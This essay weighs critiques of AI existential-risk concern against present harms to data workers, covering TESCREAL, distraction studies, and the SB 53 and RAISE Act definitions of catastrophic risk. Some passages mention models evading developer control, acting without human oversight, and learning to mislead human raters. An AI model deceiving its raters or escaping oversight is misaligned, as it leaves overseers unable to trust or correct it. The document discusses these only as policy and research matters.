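This fits ride-hailing better than data work. In the disputes over Sama, the companies mostly blamed one another, and outsourcing was a more useful excuse than software. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, Kinyua adds that politicians who want foreign investment often go along with the exploitation.

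His DAIR colleagues apply the complaint about responsibility to talk of dangerous machines. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, and she and three co-authors publicly objected. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and the prevention of "exploitative labor practices". Dinika studies those labor practices, but he didn't sign the statement.

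Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as supporting some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. They objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype" about "imagined 'powerful digital minds'". One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, also questioned the motives behind the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said its account of AI benefited supporters of the institute, which had the Musk Foundation as a major donor.

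In a 2022 Noema essay, DAIR researchers Adrienne Williams, Miceli and Gebru contrasted the popular image of sentient machines with the underpaid workers behind real systems, and called for support for workers who organise across borders. Of these texts, it is the closest to Dinika's own essay, which Noema published two years later. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", contrasted talk of extinction with harms such as wrongful arrests and wage theft by companies that manage workers through software. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, treats predictions of doom and utopia as two kinds of hype.

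Bender (2026) objects even to the name "artificial intelligence", arguing that it was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy coined it for a 1955 grant proposal because he and his co-applicants needed a label that would cover varied projects, attract money and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. This history is a good reason not to read too much into the word "intelligence", but it isn't evidence about what today's systems can do.

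The main weakness of the responsibility objection is that the pause letter addressed its demand to the laboratories. A campaign to stop companies from building something is unlikely to excuse them for building it, and a manufacturer doesn't normally reduce its liability by warning that its product could kill everyone. The two views of causation are also compatible. If an AI system did escape human control, the harm would still result from the actions of the people and corporations that built and deployed it.

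The objection is stronger against talk of risk that treats advanced AI as if nobody chose to build it. Bristow and colleagues describe common stereotypes in which alignment researchers think competition between firms and countries partly determines the future, while ethicists hold developers responsible for what they build. A chief executive who says that somebody else will build it anyway is using competition as an excuse. But a safety researcher can accept that competition is powerful and still hold the firms and countries involved responsible.

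The 2023 statement's description of digital minds as "imagined" is less convincing now that AI systems compete with experts in mathematics and programming. This doesn't show that the systems have minds or that anyone will lose control of them, but it makes those possibilities much harder to dismiss as hype.

### The ideology argument

Gebru made an early version of this argument in Wired in November 2022, soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to effective altruism. Gebru argued that the movement's money was helping to drive the pursuit of ever more general AI in the name of safety. In 2024 she and Torres published a fuller version, which grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL.

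| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits, such as ageing |
| Extropianism | An optimistic, largely libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s and 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Machines more intelligent than people will transform the world, and people should steer that change |
| Cosmism | Humanity should spread through space and merge with its machines |
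| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; here, the community around the website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good they can |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a leading moral priority |

As Silva summarises the argument, these overlapping movements took their idea of intelligence from the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who ranked people by supposed inherited ability. One direct link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was president of the British Eugenics Society. On this account, most supporters of the TESCREAL movements hope for a superintelligence that would create something like paradise, but anything powerful enough to do that could also destroy humanity. Gebru and Torres argue that this fear has made believers want to build it first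 rather than stop.

There is evidence for that last step in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which reports that the same "doomer" writings that alarm today's activists inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which created a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

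But the acronym groups people with very different aims. Someone who joined effective altruism to buy malaria nets needn't care about settling space. Even among people who fear extinction, some work at AI companies and others protest outside them. Transformer notes that Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the activist group PauseAI, spoke at a Stop the AI Race protest this year. Bristow and colleagues report that critics inside and outside the alignment field think the TESCREAL label conflates distinct ideas. They also find that ethicists and alignment researchers agree on more than their quarrel suggests, including that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously.

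More fundamentally, the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. Whether people could lose control of an advanced AI system depends on how such systems work, not on Huxley's politics.

The source of a claim matters more when we are asked to take the claim on trust. If a group says that the chance of extinction is 10% but can't show how it got the number, it is reasonable to ask who belongs to the group and who funds it. The source also matters for questions of value, such as how much weight to give to people who may live in a million years. We can't settle that by experiment, so it is worth knowing that a small and fairly uniform group has had a large influence on the answer.

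Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on this history. They say engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do everything. Many safety researchers would agree that this is a serious problem, but they mostly see it as a reason to develop better tests or to slow down. Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build systems with narrower purposes.

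Dinika's Noema essay mentions neither TESCREAL nor eugenics. He came closest to the subject on Heavybit, when he criticised "tech bros" who develop AI in Silicon Valley and export it to the rest of the world. His complaint was about concentrated power, and it would be equally valid if none of them were transhumanists.

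## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention, money or regulation available for present harms. Nature's editors took this view in 2023, when they told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and so did Hanna and Bender in Scientific American. Dinika's complaint about diverted resources is about companies that build AI, so it doesn't depend on the distraction claim.

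The claim needs separate tests for the public, for researchers and funders, and for lawmakers. A newspaper reader can worry about two dangers at once, but money that a foundation spends on one danger is not available for the other.

### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public opinion. It reports three survey experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes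 were and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines had an effect. They raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen compared with the control group. Mostly they rose slightly:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier study | Change in the June 2024 study |
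|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that fits the distraction claim, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in a larger sample in June.

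This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. But participants answered after a handful of headlines, whereas real readers see years of coverage. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could give high scores to everything, while editors have limited space on the front page. The experiments don't show whether editors drop stories about Kenyan moderators to make room for stories about extinction, and they didn't test lawmakers or funders. The immediate harms that worried participants most included bias, misinformation and job losses, and concern for data workers can't fall among people who have never heard of them.

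In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. A LessWrong essay, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in citing the same study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

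Talk of extinction may not hold much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to produce sustained public action, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If so, people campaigning to prevent extinction have a self-interested reason to talk about present harms. But those harms are presumably ones close to the audience, and an American who worries about her own job won't necessarily care more about a data labeller in Nairobi.

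### Research and money

Researchers have limited time, so a trade-off is more plausible among them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. They report that, among authors with at least two of these papers, 83% of collaborations stay within one field.

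That figure covers fewer authors than it seems to. The paper also gives figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), and all three fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every author whose papers mix the two fields. By the paper's count, those authors are 51% of the total, though it labels an author "mixed" for even a single keyword from the other field. The divide among the remaining specialists is real, since only about half of their collaborations would stay within a field if they paired at random.

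Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the share was still 53%, so most of the concentration seems to come from a general pattern in co-authorship, that a few people have very many co-authors.

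Researchers can also read and respond to the work of people they never write with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score how much 3,555 papers engaged with the other field's ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright, 26 of them from ethics, while 59 seriously tried to connect the two.

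Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper can get a low score without its authors refusing anything. Someone who writes about making image classifiers robust to noise has no particular reason to discuss exploitation. The quarrel that dominates public debate is rare in the research papers. In the few papers that engaged closely with both fields or put their concerns side by side, the model recorded 1,254 judgements about particular risks and remedies, and only 1.4% of these were rejections.

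The study also found that research on labour conditions appears much more often in ethics papers. So safety researchers do largely neglect data work, but that doesn't mean concern about existential risk diverts them from it. Without that concern, a specialist in reinforcement learning would probably still not interview moderators in Nairobi.

Diversion of money is more plausible, but the evidence is poor. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the question of funding open. Technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on existential risk, but that money harmed data workers only if some of it would otherwise have gone to them. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets or kept the money. A better place to look for diversion would be a university or government institute with a fixed budget for research on AI's harms, where a new post in one field can mean one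 fewer in another.

### The law

Lawmakers have limited time too, and two American states have written laws about catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes large AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended, imposes similar duties from January 2027. The duties these laws place on developers don't cover the working conditions of people who label data or rate answers.

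Both laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
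- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The number of Facebook moderators in Kenya diagnosed with severe PTSD is nearly three times the 50 in the definition. But their cases fall outside it because they claim that months of work made them ill, not a single incident, and what they saw was mostly people's posts rather than the output of an advanced model. The definition would also exclude a labeller who fell ill while making a chatbot safer.

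SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Amendments to the bill removed contractors from these protections, according to an analysis from the California Legislature, and most data workers work through contractors. Even if contractors had stayed covered, the protections would have been of little use to a moderator who wanted to expose bad counselling, because that isn't a catastrophic danger. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

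SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover data workers, but that doesn't show that concern about catastrophe is the reason. Evidence for that would be a labour bill that lawmakers dropped or weakened to make room for SB 53. Neither law cancels other protections. The RAISE Act leaves developers' duties under other laws in force, and SB 53 overrides local rules only on managing catastrophic risk.

These laws could even help data workers. California can't inspect an office in Nairobi, but it already requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Legislators could require that report to state who labelled the data, through which contractors and at what pay. The New York office that enforces the RAISE Act will publish annual reports from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law, so it could propose the same requirement.

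Policymakers who stopped focusing on catastrophe would not necessarily turn to data workers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes the conclusions of a House of Lords committee that considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers. The near-term risks the committee mentioned were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Moderators look at several of these all day, so a government that took the committee's advice could easily add to their traumatic work.

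Roytburg and Miller similarly complain that international reports concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness. They cite the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, but their description seems too harsh, since one of that report's three categories of risk covers AI's broader effects on society. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same three categories. Still, a report can discuss AI's effects on society without discussing the people who help to make AI.

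### Does an uncertain catastrophe deserve priority?

Even if concern about extinction did draw some attention away from present harms, it might be right to accept that. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the Nature editorial, sums up the sensible rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously.

Simple arithmetic explains the appeal of reducing extinction risk. With about eight billion people alive, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, which few charities can match. But nobody can measure so small a change. The true figure might be a hundredth of that or zero, and the project could even raise the risk if it helped companies build dangerous systems faster. Providing a moderator with an outside therapist would do far less expected good, but someone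 can check whether the moderator gets better.

This reasoning is useful to a donor choosing between causes, but it doesn't excuse an employer. A company that thinks its product could kill everyone still has to pay its cleaners and keep its buildings safe. Labellers' pay and counselling are also part of the cost of making a chatbot, so they don't need to come out of a budget for safety research. A large developer, at least, should therefore be able to work on both problems at once.

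Critics often add that existential risk is speculative, and even Hoes and Gilardi call the existential-risk narrative "largely speculative". That description was easier to defend when they ran their surveys in 2024. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). The same month, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacks since September ("UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks", November 2026).

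Arguments about extinction assume very capable AI, which now exists. Extinction is still uncertain, because an AI system that can prove a famous theorem won't necessarily escape human control, and the British agency described the cyberattacks as faster and cheaper, not new. The attacks also make it harder to divide AI's harms into present ones for ethicists and future ones for safety researchers, because safety researchers warned about AI-assisted hacking, which now has victims.

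None of this weakens the evidence about data workers. A proof about prime numbers doesn't change the terms of a Sama contract or a moderator's score on a distress questionnaire. Better models may spare future workers from reading descriptions of child abuse, but they won't undo the harm to those who have already read them. And the more useful AI becomes, the harder it is for its developers to claim that they can't afford decent working conditions.

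### Attempts to join the two concerns

Dinika has tried to broaden the idea of safety to include workers. His project for the 2025–2026 Mila fellowship was called "Governing AI From Below: Worker-Centred Frameworks for Global Algorithmic Safety and Accountability". The programme has ended, and Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications* lists five papers, none of them his. Most of the other fellows have no paper there either. Until he publishes the frameworks, it is hard to say what they would require of a company beyond the reforms in his Noema essay.

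As part of the fellowship, he co-hosted a roundtable at the University of Bremen on 27 February 2026. According to Digital Constitutionalism's *Algorithmic Accountability from Below*, it was planned to bring data workers together with researchers, policy specialists and experts on technical standards. The inclusion of standards experts is interesting because Dinika's proposed independent inspectorate has no obvious government backer, while a company can write a standard into its contract with a supplier in any country. But a standard would be easy to ignore without inspections, so it could only be part of the answer.

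In April, the Global Center on AI Governance and Careful Industries held a two-day workshop in Nairobi, with contributions from Kenya's Data Labelers Association. The workshop treated AI safety as covering whether a system is "safely made" as well as whether it is safe to deploy, use and maintain. On this view, a company would have to answer for both, which resolves the ambiguity in Malgwi's essay. The centre presented research on data workers' conditions at the workshop and plans to publish it.

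Several of the centre's researchers also worked on the African agenda by Segun and colleagues. They warn that if powerful countries treat AI safety as a technical subject, they may overlook its social and economic effects, which could be especially severe in Africa. Only 26.8% of the African states they assessed had taken any concrete action on AI's safety, accuracy or reliability. They propose an African AI safety institute, which could be well placed to study data work because many of the workplaces are on the continent.

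Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, also want safety researchers to take labour seriously, but mainly because AI may take people's jobs. They recommend support for displaced workers and payment for artists and writers whose work trains AI models. Data workers can lose their jobs to AI too, so they would also need that support. Without it, moderators who want machines to handle the worst material could be left with no job and no help if that happened.

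Hazra and colleagues also connect labour with loss of control. They argue that people influence institutions partly because institutions need their work, so replacing that work could leave people with less power over what happens to them. On this view, workers' bargaining power is a safety issue. This is consistent with Dinika's demand that workers should have authority over AI, though he and they came to the subject in different ways.

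The remedies also overlap to some extent. Of the 38 safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging the fields, 13 discussed public oversight with real knowledge and enforceable powers, compared with one of the 21 ethics papers. Dinika's inspectorate would need the same knowledge and powers. Safety researchers who have worked out how to audit a secretive AI company might have useful advice on auditing its contractors.

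Concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms may overlap most practically in the ratings. Hazra and colleagues cite research in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people. A rater with two minutes per answer is presumably easier to fool than one with ten, so a safety team that wants reliable ratings and a union that wants lower quotas would both gain from slower work. But this shared interest doesn't cover a labeller who marks every passage correctly and is still made ill by the work. In her case, the company's only reason to help is that it harmed her.
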